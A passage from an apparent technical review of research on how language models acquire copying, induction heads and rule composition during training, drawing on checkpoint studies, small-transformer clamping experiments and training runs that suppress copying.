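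The same problem affects scores for whole answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each of the last nine right 80% of the time when the earlier ones are correct. Suppose also that its accuracy on the first token jumps from 10% to 90% between two checkpoints.

| Score | Before the jump | After the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all ten tokens | 73% | 81% |
| First token only | 10% | 90% |
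| Whole answer without help | 1% | 12% |

With a pass mark of 50%, the ability would appear before the jump if measured by the average, at the jump if measured by the first token, and at neither checkpoint if measured by the whole answer.

Scoring only the first token is common and has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't test continuation. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) selects its test items for function vectors so that the first token identifies the answer. Feucht and colleagues counted a translation as correct if its first token was right. This is reasonable for short answers, but the date it gives for an ability may reflect when a model learns to recognise the task from the prompt, as in OLMo before step 50,000.

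The choice also affects comparisons between copying and other abilities. Tests on repeated random tokens mostly measure whether a model can continue a repetition that has already begun, while few-shot tests with one-token answers measure only whether it can start one. Few-shot learning could therefore appear later than copying partly because models learn to continue a sequence before they learn to start one. Reporting accuracy separately for each position in the answer would help distinguish starting from continuing.

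## Copying an example and combining definitions into a new answer

Some prompts define two things separately and ask for a combination that none of the examples shows. Copying an example then gives a wrong answer, even though the prompt contains every piece of the right one. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used made-up words to track both the copied answer and the combined one through training. In OLMo-2-7B, the right part of the question began to matter more than the closest example roughly a trillion tokens before accuracy rose above chance.

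### One prompt with two plausible answers

The prompts teach a small invented language in which, for example, one ending expresses size and a second expresses number. A short version looks like this:

| Line of the prompt | What it shows |
|---|---|
| small dap = dap-il | "Small" adds "il" |
| big trum = trum-or | "Big" adds "or" |
| one fen = fen-um | "One" adds "um" |
| many pab = pab-nak | "Many" adds "nak" |
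| small one gib = gib-il-um | The size ending comes first |
| small many vok = vok-il-nak | The same order again |
| big one zud = zud-or-um | The closest example |
| big many wug = | The question |

Combining the definitions gives "wug-or-nak". The closest example is "big one zud", because it shares "big" with the question, and copying its endings gives "wug-or-um". The full prompts contain two examples of each kind in random order. The words, the endings and the missing combination change from prompt to prompt, so a model can't have memorised the answer.

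Once the model has written "wug-or", literal induction favours copying "um", which follows "or" in "zud-or-um". It could also make the model stop after one ending, because "or" ends the line in "trum-or". To write "nak", the model has to look up "many" instead.

### The margin and what controls it

The margin between the two answers is

$$m = \ln p_{\text{rule}} - \ln p_{\text{copy}},$$

where the two probabilities are those the model gives to "wug-or-nak" and "wug-or-um". At a margin of 2 nats, the right answer is about 7.4 times as probable as the copied one, and the copied answer's share of their joint probability is 0.12. Of 17 finished models, six gave the copied answer a share of at least 0.70 and eight gave it at most 0.30. Size did not decide the matter, since the share was 0.80 in Pythia-12B and 0.09 in the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

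To find out which part of the prompt drives the margin, Yang and colleagues prevented the position where the answer begins from attending to certain tokens. They blocked either the closest ending ("um" in "zud-or-um") or the requested value ("many" in the question), and compared the two effects:

$$D = \text{mean}\big(|\Delta m_{\text{ending}}| - |\Delta m_{\text{value}}|\big)$$

D is positive if the closest ending matters more and negative if the requested value does. In Pythia-2.8B, blocking the closest ending raised the average margin from −2.1 to +2.6, which reversed the model's preference. In Qwen3-8B, the same block raised the margin by only 0.9, while blocking the requested value lowered it from 8.9 to −1.5, so D was about −9.5.

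Both measures concern only the second ending, because the two answers share "wug-or". D also depends partly on the margin itself, because the margin can fall further when the model can't attend to "many" if the model strongly favours the right answer to begin with.

### OLMo-2-7B from 11 billion to 3.6 trillion tokens

| What the model does | Pass mark | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the new word | 85% | 11 billion |
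| Gives the first ending when asked only for that | 70% | 76 billion |
| Writes combinations that the prompt shows | 50% | 224 billion |
| Gives the second ending when asked only for that | 70% | 338 billion |
| Relies more on the requested value than on the closest ending | D below 0 | 336 to 630 billion |
| Ranks the right answer first of four | 25% | 1.5 to 1.8 trillion |
| Writes the missing combination | 15% | 3.6 trillion |

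The model does learn the parts first, but it learns the last one only shortly before it combines them. "Many" determines the second ending, and the model learned to supply second endings on their own at about 338 billion tokens. The requested value may have begun to control the answer simply because the model could now use it. The timing of the switch is also somewhat uncertain. When Yang and colleagues adjusted D for the size of the margin, the switch moved earlier, to between 168 and 336 billion tokens.

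Accuracy rises later partly because the model has to get both endings right on that test, whose four choices pair each of the two size endings with each of the two number endings. By 630 billion tokens, the right answer was about as probable as the copied one, yet it ranked first on fewer than a quarter of the prompts. If it beat the copied answer about half the time, an answer with the wrong first ending must have outranked it on at least a quarter of the prompts.

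The need to get every step right in the same answer can't explain the whole delay before the model writes the answer unaided. After 338 billion training tokens, the model copied the new word at least 85% of the time and gave each ending correctly about 70% of the time. If these steps were independent, it would have written the missing combination on about 42% of prompts. It didn't reach 15% until 3.6 trillion tokens.

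The mistakes suggest that the model copies the one-ending pattern of "trum-or" instead of combining the definitions. The released OLMo-2-7B, which had some further training, writes the right form on 30% of prompts and the copied form on only 4%. On 63%, it stops after one ending. The length of the answer isn't the problem, because the model had long been able to write two endings when an example showed the combination.

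A second version of the test uses short codes and no made-up word. In this version, OLMo-2-7B passed the same mark for accuracy at 143 billion tokens, about ten times earlier than in the made-up-word version, and the same mark for unaided writing at 131 billion, about 27 times earlier. By then it could evidently combine two definitions at least some of the time. Much of the delay in the made-up-word version must therefore come from something about the words, though it is unclear which difference between the versions matters. This favours task demands over a missing general ability to combine as the explanation. The component abilities don't clearly come first in the code version either, since the model didn't reach the 50% mark for writing combinations shown in the prompt until 815 billion tokens.

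### How often the order recurs

Yang and colleagues also tested the final versions of 16 other released models. Marin-8B, Comma-v0.1, SmolLM3-3B and OLMo-3-7B met their criterion by ranking the right answer first on at least half of the prompts. Apertus-8B did so on 42%, and the remaining eleven on between 1% and 17%. The team then tracked six of the 16 models, and eleven older series including OLMo-2-7B, across their saved checkpoints. Seven of these 17 training runs ended above chance.

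| Training run | Requested value first outweighs closest ending | Right answer first beats copied one | Right answer first of four on over 25% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 630 billion | 630 billion | 1.7 trillion |
| OLMo-3-7B | 600 billion | 1.3 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Comma-v0.1 | 545 billion | 818 billion | 818 billion |
| OLMo-2-13B | 336 billion | 2.5 trillion | 2.5 trillion |
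| SmolLM3-3B | 1.9 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 4.1 trillion |
| OLMo-7B (April 2024) | 838 billion | 838 billion | 2.0 trillion |
| Marin-8B | By 2.7 trillion | By 2.7 trillion | By 2.7 trillion |

Each date is the first checkpoint at which a change appears. All three changes had already appeared in Marin-8B by its first public checkpoint, so their order in that run is unknown. In the other six runs, control shifted before accuracy rose. The preference between the two answers always changed at the same checkpoint as one of the other two events, so the evidence here is better for two separate onsets than for three.

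The shift didn't always last. In OLMo-2-13B, D became positive again at 630 billion tokens before turning negative for good. In the April 2024 OLMo run, it stayed near zero until 2.3 trillion tokens, after accuracy had already risen. In SmolLM3-3B, the closest ending later regained most of its influence. Only OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-3-7B and Comma-v0.1 passed all six of the team's checks for a clean order, and the same institute trained both OLMo models.

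The test's design also partly determines which ability appears first. Only the requested value distinguishes the right answer from the copied one, so a model can't reliably choose correctly without using that value. The length of the gap between the two abilities is therefore more informative than their order.

None of the ten runs that ended below chance showed a lasting shift. In two of them, Amber-7B and a version of Pythia-1.4B, the influence of the closest ending fell below half its peak, but the models still preferred the copied answer. So copying can weaken without the model learning to combine the definitions.

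### Weakening the heads that copy

The team tested this directly in SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million weights. They trained it for about a billion more tokens, adding a penalty whenever the ten heads that contributed most to the copied answer attended to the closest ending. Those heads' attention to that ending fell from about 0.3 to less than 0.01, and the margin moved towards the right answer. But the copied answer still had a share of about 0.56, D stayed positive, and the model never wrote the missing combination.

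If the model could already form the right answer and copying was only overriding it, penalizing copying should have revealed that answer. It did not, which counts against the simplest version of the task-demands explanation, at least in a model this small. However, the penalty covered only ten heads, and others may have continued to copy.

*Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) proposes that models compose rules through the kind of matching between layers that induction heads perform. In an experiment that bears on whether induction heads do the combining, Yang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 16 heads with the highest induction scores in two Pythia models. They made the replacement where the answer begins, using outputs from other prompts.

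| Written without choices | Pythia-1.4B, early checkpoint | Pythia-2.8B, finished |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations shown in the prompt | 66% → 26% | 81% → 56% |
| Missing combination | 3% → 7% | 5% → 11% |

The Pythia models got worse at copying but not at combining definitions, as expected if combining was wrongly credited to induction heads. But these models could barely combine definitions to begin with, so the test could hardly have shown a decline. The same test on Qwen3-8B, which writes the missing combination on 93% of prompts, would show whether a model that can do the task relies on its induction heads. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports that abstractive abilities still emerge at similar points when training suppresses copying from the start, which is consistent with the Pythia result.

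### A small amount of practice

Training on the task had a far larger effect. The team took SmolLM2-1.7B after 2.1 trillion tokens of training and continued training it with 3% of the text replaced by synthetic documents. Each document defined some endings and then answered questions that depended on them, using words and endings that did not appear in the test. Within 50 million tokens, about 1.5 million of them from these documents, the copied answer's share fell from 0.82 to nearly zero, and the model wrote the missing combination on 56% of prompts. After a billion tokens it did so on 99%, compared with 1% for a copy trained further on only ordinary text.

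Real passages that define a term and later use it had no such effect, which evidently required questions whose answers depended on the definitions. At least in SmolLM2-360M, documents that showed every requested combination on another word worked about as well, so the questions did not have to request combinations missing from the document.

The ability therefore appeared after very little practice, even though training on trillions of tokens hadn't produced it. One possible explanation is that most of the mechanism already existed but received too weak a signal. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) found something similar for ABA patterns in Gemma 2-2B. With one example in the prompt, the model got 17% right. Accuracy rose to 88% when Wessel inserted the outputs that the relevant heads produce after ten examples, so the later stages of the circuit could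 already use a stronger signal. However, the experiment varied the number of examples given to a fully trained model, not the amount of training.

Patching gives less support to this explanation in the models that copy. Yang and colleagues replaced a model's internal state at the requested value with its state from a prompt that asked for the other value. The Pythia models then produced the newly requested form on 59% to 69% of prompts that showed that combination, but on at most 8% of prompts that didn't. They could respond to the question without being able to build a new answer, as the composition explanation predicts for a model that lacks a further part. Patching SmolLM2's internal states from after practice into the same model before practice could help decide between the two explanations.

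The model learned a narrow skill. The practice documents also improved performance on the code version and a version based on Quechua nouns, but none of the five larger models trained on them met the criterion for transfer to other composition tasks. OLMo-2-7B lost 17 to 22 percentage points on one of those tasks. Exercises that defined labels and then asked about them raised SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy with made-up labels by 4 to 18 points on three unfamiliar datasets, but did not change its performance on the made-up-word test. Following definitions in a prompt seems to be several abilities, so it would be a mistake to credit them all to one mechanism.

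### Fine-tuning on the task itself

The long gap between control and accuracy disappeared when Yang and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B directly on the task. They had predicted that D would turn negative at least 250 updates before accuracy rose, but both changes had happened by their first measurement, at update 250. When they measured every ten updates, accuracy passed chance at update 10 or 20 and D turned negative at update 20, so accuracy rose before D turned negative or at about the same time.

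The influence of the closest ending also did not have to fade first, since the influence of the requested value grew from about 2 nats to more than 20 while the closest ending remained influential. In another run, which used only requests for combinations that the prompt showed, copying initially became much stronger. Even so, by update 500 the model ranked the missing combination first on half of the prompts.

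So a model doesn't have to go through a long period of control without accuracy before it learns to combine definitions. In ordinary training, the gap probably reflects how rarely this skill helps predict the text. The result is still compatible with composition, since fine-tuning could build a missing part quickly, but it means the trillion-token delay is weak evidence of how hard that part is to build.

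### Whether combined abilities come after their parts

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* examines the same question using ordinary tasks. It tracks when models from several families learn 53 simple tasks and 38 combined ones, over up to a trillion training tokens. One combined task turns "run" into "RUNNING", which requires both forming the "-ing" form and switching to capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. It emerged before only one part in 19 cases and before both in three.

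The 54 cases are weaker evidence of dependence than they seem. A combined task can appear later than its parts simply because both parts must be right, even if the model needs nothing new to combine them.

The exceptions depend on how the researchers tested the parts. All three cases in which a combined task came before both parts involve finding a first letter. In the published example, the stand-alone test asks for the first letter of a sentence, while the combined tasks start from a single word, so the test of the supposed part may have been harder. The dependencies between tasks are also based on how the tasks were designed, and the study doesn't show that a model uses the same method for the simple task and for that step of the combined one.

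Training data can reverse the order. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained networks on artificial logic problems, some of which combined the answers to others. When the combined problems were only 1.1 times as frequent as their parts, the networks learned the parts first. At five times the frequency, they learned most of the combined problems before their parts, apparently by finding direct solutions. This fits the effect of the practice documents, which also increased how often the training text required combinations.

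Other changes to the training data also affect when abilities appear, without an obvious change in the rule. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a small model on formal logical derivations before ordinary text. On 17 of the tasks from *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, including combined tasks, it reached 80% average accuracy with 36 billion fewer tokens of ordinary text than a model that had not trained on the derivations first. They ran each condition only once at full length.

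A model may also divide a task into different parts than researchers expect. People add numbers from the units upwards, because each column can carry into the next. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, found that small models adding four numbers learned the highest digit of the answer first and worked down, even when they had to write the units first. The highest digit is the only one that any single input digit helps to predict by itself. The models depended on it to learn the lower digits, and failed to learn them when the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one.

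## Few-shot labelling in small transformers, part by part

Researchers can seldom tell which part of a mechanism had to form before an ability could appear in a large language model, because the model has hundreds of attention heads and each training run is expensive. Some researchers therefore train tiny transformers, the same type of network as most language models, on one artificial task. These transformers have two layers with only a few heads in each, so researchers can inspect every head and hold any of them fixed while the rest of the network learns. An ordinary induction head needs at least two layers to form.

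### Holding a part fixed throughout training

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, used a labelling task with images of handwritten characters. Each prompt shows two characters, each followed by a label, then repeats one of them, and the network has to predict its label. There are 50 characters and five labels, and the pairings change from prompt to prompt, so the network can't memorise them. The network has two layers with eight heads each, and a training run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop.

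Accuracy first settled at about 50%. Guessing among all five labels would be right only 20% of the time, so the network had learned to give one of the two labels in the prompt. Accuracy then jumped to 99.99% as heads in the second layer began to attend more to the right label than to the wrong one. The billion-weight language model that Ren and colleagues trained also matched the answer format before it chose the right label.

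To find out what delayed the jump, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping, which sets part of the network's internal activity to its ideal value at every step of training while the rest of the network learns. For example, they made one first-layer head attend entirely to the preceding position from the start. Ablating or patching a checkpoint can show whether a part works at that point in training, but not whether its absence was delaying the development of other parts.

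They ran these experiments on a network with only one active head in the second layer.

| Supplied from the start | Still to be learned | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | A plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the preceding position | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole first-layer step | Matching and copying | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 |
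| Copying | The first-layer step and matching | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 |
| The first-layer step and matching | Copying | Smoothly from the start |
| The first-layer step and copying | Matching | Almost smoothly |

Based on this, Singh and colleagues divide the induction mechanism into three subcircuits that must work together: the previous-token head's step in the first layer, and the induction head's matching and copying steps. Earlier work had treated copying as easy and focused on the other two.

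Supplying the first-layer step made the remaining task slightly easier than it is in an ordinary network, where the second layer has to separate the information passed on by the first layer from what was already at that position. The clamp kept the two apart, so it may exaggerate how much of the delay comes from the first layer.

**Illustration.** Three parts that each improve gradually can still produce a sudden jump. Singh and colleagues show this with three vectors, but single numbers are enough. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the strengths of the three parts, with an ideal value of 1 each, and let the loss be $\frac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$. Training then changes *a* at the rate

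$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1-abc)\,bc,$$

and the other two in the same way. If all three start at 0.1, *bc* is only 0.01 and *a* hardly moves. If *b* and *c* are already 1, *a* starts to grow 90 times as fast.

| Parts still to be learned | Time until *abc* reaches 0.05 | Time until *abc* reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 7.3 | 9.1 |
| Two | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| One | Above 0.05 from the start | 0.6 |

With three parts to learn, the network seems to make almost no progress for 80% of the time. Each part gets a useful training signal only when the others work to some degree, so all three speed up together. This is also why measuring the parts at successive checkpoints can mislead. When Singh and colleagues did this in an ordinary run, copying seemed to appear suddenly too, although it develops smoothly when the other parts already work.

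### More characters delay matching, more labels delay copying

Singh and colleagues then made the task harder by adding characters or labels, and each change delayed the jump. The two delays look alike in the loss curve, but they used clamping to show that the causes differ. With more characters, the network took longer to learn matching, while copying developed as fast as before. With more labels, copying took much longer and matching was unaffected.

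These results make task demands and composition hard to separate. More labels place a heavier demand on the same mechanism, but they delay the ability through only one of the mechanism's parts. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason, but they did not test this.

Their network also formed more induction heads than the task required. After training, disabling the strongest head lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and disabling any other head made almost no difference. But when they trained the network with only one active head in its second layer, the jump came later, whichever head they chose. Heads that seem useless in a finished model may therefore have helped the ability appear earlier.

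### Longer prompts, slower formation

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* provides a theory of the order in which the parts form, using a simplified network that is given *N* labelled items and has to output the label of one of them. Three adjustable numbers are enough to form an induction head in this network, and they correspond roughly to the three subcircuits.

The output forms first, in a time proportional to *N*. Before the network has learned where to attend, its second layer returns an average of everything in the prompt. The right label makes up a share of roughly 1/*N* of that average, so passing it on already helps a little. (This would also explain the 50% plateau, when the network gives both labels in the prompt equal weight.)

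Matching forms next. The untrained first layer also returns an average, so each label's position contains a trace of its own item, again with a share of about 1/*N*. The second layer can use this trace to connect the queried item with its label. Two factors of 1/*N* make the training signal proportional to 1/*N*², so matching takes time proportional to *N*² to form. Attention to the preceding position forms last, even though it acts first when the network runs. It follows soon after matching, because its training signal is strong once matching has formed.

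Doubling the number of items should make the induction head take four times as long to form. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that the inputs are perfectly distinct, that the question always concerns the last item, and that only the three numbers can change.

Other settings give different laws. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained networks to predict sequences of random states. In their theory, the time grows as *N*/log *N*, where *N* is now the length of the sequence, if the network predicts only the last state, and as about 2*N*/(log *N*)² if it predicts every state. They confirmed the first law in simplified networks, but report that more sophisticated training methods introduce effects their theory doesn't capture.

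In language models, longer texts have the opposite effect. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads form after more training tokens but fewer updates.

| Setting | Updates needed after doubling the length |
|---|---|
| Items with labels | 4 times as many |
| Random states, last one predicted | About 1.8 times, from 256 to 512 states |
| Random states, all predicted | About 1.6 times, from 256 to 512 states |
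| Language models, by Aoyama and colleagues' formula | About 0.65 times |

One likely reason is that a longer text gives a language model more predictions to learn from at each update. That can't be the only reason, because the small networks that predict every state also slow down. Natural text also differs in that a name often recurs soon after it first appears. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* suggests that this clustering shortens the effective length of the prompt.

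### Two strategies that share a layer

In the 2024 task, the network could get the right label only from the prompt. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), each of 12,800 characters kept the same label throughout training. The prompt still contained a different drawing of the queried character with its label, so the network could either copy the label from the prompt or remember it from training.

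The transformer first learned to copy the label that followed the same character in the prompt. Later, it attended to the label that the character had in training, even if the prompt put that label after a different character. This second strategy is a hybrid, because it relies on memory but fails when the label from training isn't in the prompt.

The researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt to see which strategy determined the network's output. A network that copies from the prompt then gives the swapped label, while a network that relies on memory gives the original label. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and during that time the network's output went from depending mainly on copying to depending mainly on memory.

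Almost all the change took place in the first layer. Its heads switched from attending to the preceding position to attending to the current one, while the second-layer heads kept finding and copying a label. When the researchers replaced the second layer of earlier checkpoints with the final one, the networks behaved much as before, except at checkpoints from the very start of training. When they froze the first layer partway through training, the balance between the strategies stayed as it was at that point.

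The induction heads therefore survived as part of another circuit. In language models too, a head's induction score could fall because earlier heads have changed what they pass on, even if the head itself has not changed. Yin and Steinhardt's evidence that induction heads turn into function-vector heads doesn't rule this out.

The hybrid strategy also helped copying to appear. When the labels changed from prompt to prompt, so that only copying could work, the network stayed on a plateau for a long time. It learned quickly once the researchers gave it the second layer from the end of the earlier run. That layer might have helped because it had been through a copying stage, so they also tried second layers from a network that could only ever use the hybrid strategy. Layers taken between 9.8 million and 31.5 million training sequences still helped, but earlier and later ones did not. The later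 ones had probably become too specialised.

The hybrid strategy doesn't always eventually replace copying. Singh and colleagues found that copying persisted when the prompt contained exactly the same drawing as the question. This also held in a 12-layer network.

### Inferring a task when the answer is missing

In abstractive tasks, the model has to infer the task from the examples and supply an answer that isn't in the prompt. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) built an artificial version of this problem. There are three tasks, each of which randomly assigns 32 labels to 64 kinds of item. The prompt contains four items with their labels under one task, followed by another item for the network to label. The network has to learn all three assignments in training and infer from the examples which one applies.

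With one head in each of its two layers, the network improved in three jumps, each to a higher level of accuracy.

| Accuracy | First layer | Second layer | Information used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | The final position attends to itself | The final position attends to itself | Only the queried item, which has up to three possible labels |
| About 75% | The final position attends to the labels | The final position attends to itself | The item and the labels, but not which label belongs to which example |
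| 100% | Each label attends to its own item | The final position attends to the labels | The item and the complete examples |

The second level is surprisingly high for a network that ignores which label goes with which item. Minegishi and colleagues explain it with a simpler version that has two tasks and *K* items, each with its own label. Suppose the queried item's label is 5 in one task and 2 in the other. If 2 appears in the prompt, it belongs to another item, so the answer must be 5. One of the four examples rules out the wrong label in this way with probability 4/(*K* − 1), and otherwise the network has to guess. Its expected accuracy is therefore

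$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{K-1},$$

or 79% with eight items and 56% with 32. Networks limited to this circuit matched the prediction almost perfectly. In the main experiment several items share a label, so elimination isn't reliable. But some labels are more common in one task than in another, which probably gives the network similar clues.

The circuit behind the 75% plateau should also work when the examples' labels are shuffled, and accuracy on such prompts did rise when the circuit formed. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that language models contain similar circuits, which would explain why random labels in the examples sometimes reduce their accuracy only slightly.

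With two or more heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly instead of in jumps. In a network with two heads per layer, one head kept using only the queried item, while the other developed the circuit that uses complete examples. Before developing that circuit, the second head abruptly took on the pattern of the middle circuit at around step 30,000. Abrupt circuit changes could therefore also underlie the gradual rise in few-shot accuracy that Yin and Steinhardt found in Pythia.

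The number of jumps also depended on how many examples the prompt contained. With 16 or more instead of four, even the single-head network reached 100% in one jump.

### A missing part or a new circuit

A plateau followed by a jump in accuracy can mean either that a circuit has acquired its last part or that one circuit has replaced another, and the accuracy curve alone doesn't show which. In the 2024 labelling task, the network was already giving labels from the prompt at 50% accuracy, and it later added the matching it needed to choose between them. In the task with missing answers, the network already had a complete circuit at 75% accuracy, but a different circuit later replaced it.

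Minegishi and colleagues tested the circuits separately by restricting each network to one circuit's attention patterns from the start of training. Networks restricted to the first or second circuit stayed at that circuit's level of accuracy, while the network restricted to the third went straight to 100%. The third circuit could therefore form without the earlier ones, even though the unrestricted network always developed them first under the standard settings.

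The copying and hybrid strategies fall between these two cases, because the network replaced half of a circuit and kept the rest. Removing the earlier solution should delay the ability if the later solution needs something from it, but should make the ability appear sooner if the earlier solution merely gets in the way.

### Simpler solutions and competing circuits

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) found a case in which the earlier solution seems to hinder the later one. They trained two-layer networks on Markov chains, sequences in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Each sequence had its own probabilities, so the network had to estimate them from the earlier states in that sequence.

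Suppose there are two states, A and B, and A has been followed by B seven times and by A once. The best estimate of the probability that B follows A is (7 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 80%. An induction head can approximate this by attending to the states that followed earlier A's and averaging them. During training, the networks first gave all states the same probability, then predicted each state by how often it had occurred overall, and only later took the current state into account.

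When Edelman and colleagues trained networks on chains where the overall frequencies of states didn't help with prediction, the networks learned the induction solution much sooner, even when tested on the original kind of chain. This suggests the frequency solution had delayed induction, although the altered chains may also have made the transitions between states easier to learn.

Gibson and colleagues used a similar task but drew all the training sequences from a fixed set of chains. A network could then either estimate the probabilities with an induction head or recognise which chain in the set had produced the sequence. In the second mechanism, which they call a task recognition head, the second layer averages information about all neighbouring pairs of states into one vector that identifies the chain. An MLP layer then uses this vector to make the prediction. When they inserted the vector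 from one chain into a run on another, the network predicted as if the sequence came from the first chain.

| Chains in the training set | What the network does |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Learns to recognise the chains and forms no induction head |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Forms an induction head, then switches to recognising the chains |
| More than about 7,000 | Keeps the induction head |

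The lower threshold depends on whether the induction head forms before the network memorises the chains. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorising more chains takes longer. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction head, the threshold roughly doubled. When they told the network which chain it was seeing, which made memorising faster, the threshold rose about tenfold. The upper threshold seems to reflect how many chains the network can store.

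In the middle range, the order resembles the one in Pythia, where induction heads form before function-vector heads, whose output also identifies a task. Both mechanisms in the small network need the first layer to attend to the preceding state. But the small network switches mechanisms because it can memorise its training chains, and it then does worse on new ones. Function-vector heads improve few-shot accuracy on new questions, so they probably take over for a different reason.

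Chance can also determine which mechanism forms. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on 94 chains, varying only the random seed. Some formed an induction head early, and others had not formed one after 50,000 iterations. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) compares 12 runs of a three-layer network in which three induction circuits compete. Many of the dates for language models come from a single run, so chance may have affected them too.

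### From two layers to language models

Induction also seems to depend on an earlier part in language models, although the evidence is uneven. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) disabled eight or nine previous-token heads in three finished models and tested the models on artificial repetitions.

| Model | Accuracy when intact | Previous-token heads disabled | Random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
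| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

Only the Pythia result is clear. OLMo had almost no accuracy to begin with, and in OLMoE, disabling random heads caused most of the same drop in accuracy. The experiment also can't show which part formed last, because all three models had finished training.

There is also evidence that induction heads in language models can form suddenly without a sudden cause. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the training samples that contributed most to the heads were spread evenly over training, although the induction scores jumped within a short period. Influential samples from outside that period worked when the researchers moved them into it, and the heads continued to develop even when 95% of the samples in the period were masked. Parts that strengthen each other would produce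 this pattern, but the experiment did not examine the parts separately.

There is less evidence from language models for the circuit that infers a task. Minegishi and colleagues gave GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model, two film reviews with their sentiment and asked for the sentiment of a third. As in the small network, labels attended to their own reviews mostly in early layers, and the final position attended to the labels mostly in later ones. But the figures are averages over all heads in each layer of a fully trained model, and the researchers did not disable any heads to test whether the model used them.

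Clamping would be the most direct way to find out what delays a late ability in a language model. According to Singh and colleagues, each clamped iteration takes about three times as much computation as measuring a checkpoint, though training may need far fewer iterations if the isolated part learns quickly. Deciding what to supply is harder. Researchers know exactly where each head should attend for literal copying, but for translation they would have to supply a representation of a word's meaning, and they don't know what its ideal value would be early in training.

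## Training runs that discourage or encourage copying

Changing what a language model learns from is easier than clamping its components. If induction heads must form before a model can translate or label from examples, those abilities should appear later or not at all in a training run where the heads hardly form.

The order in which abilities appear can't test this directly, and nor can an ablation, because they don't show what the model would have learned if the induction heads had never formed.

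### Removing the reward for copying

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* describes two models with a billion weights each, both trained on 41.7 billion tokens with Pythia's settings. One was an ordinary model, and the other was trained without the loss on any token that an induction head could have predicted. This method is called Hapax, after *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text.

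Hapax ignores the token at position *j* if it and the token before it have already occurred together:

$$(x_{j-1}, x_j) = (x_{i-1}, x_i) \quad \text{for some } i < j.$$

In "lamp river nine lamp river", the second "river" doesn't count toward the loss because "lamp river" has occurred before. The model still receives the token as input, but training doesn't reward predicting it. This rule excluded 31.7% of all tokens.

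Hapax also discourages copying, because wherever a token still counts toward the loss, copying what followed the previous token earlier in the text gives the wrong answer. For example, if the text continues with "lamp cloud", the pair is new, so "cloud" counts, and a model that predicts "river" again has a higher loss.

The researchers trained a third model to check whether copying suffers just because fewer tokens count. For its first 5,000 steps, they ignored the same number of tokens but chose them at random. They then tested all three models on sequences of 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, and each model had to supply the missing 25th.

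| Model at step 5,000 | Accuracy at copying random tokens | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random tokens ignored | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| Hapax | 13.3% | 3.76 |

The effect therefore depends on which tokens are chosen, not how many. The suppression later weakened somewhat. At the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy was 66% below the ordinary model's, which would put the Hapax model at roughly 30% if the ordinary model still scored about 94%.

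In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%. In the Hapax model only one did, and its score rose gradually over 1,800 steps. Heads that attended to the right token were also less likely to copy it. Of the ten heads with the highest scores in the Hapax model, six lowered the right token's probability, compared with two in the ordinary model.

The team had first tried to suppress the heads themselves. When they penalised attention to the token that an induction head should copy, the model learned to attend one position away and still copied correctly. When they reset every head whose prefix-matching score passed 0.3, a model with 160 million weights formed about three times as many induction heads as usual. Models evidently keep learning to copy as long as copying helps them predict the text.

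### Abstractive tasks without copying

The researchers then tested both models on 34 abstractive tasks, with five examples per prompt. Target-excluded prompts contain no examples with the same answer as the new question, whereas standard prompts may include one by chance. The researchers also trained a larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion weights, on 52.4 billion tokens.

| Average accuracy | Ordinary | Hapax |
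|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights, standard | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| 1 billion weights, target-excluded | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| 2.8 billion weights, standard | 23.0% | 25.2% |
| 2.8 billion weights, target-excluded | 18.4% | 30.3% |

Hapax training reduced accuracy much more on extractive tasks, which depend on copying, than on abstractive tasks, where average accuracy hardly changed. On picking the first of three words, the smaller ordinary model scored 94.9% and the Hapax model 19.1%, which is worse than choosing one of the three at random.

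On most of the abstractive tasks, the models were more accurate with five examples than with one, so they were learning something from the examples and not just relying on general knowledge.

### How copying labels distorts both scores

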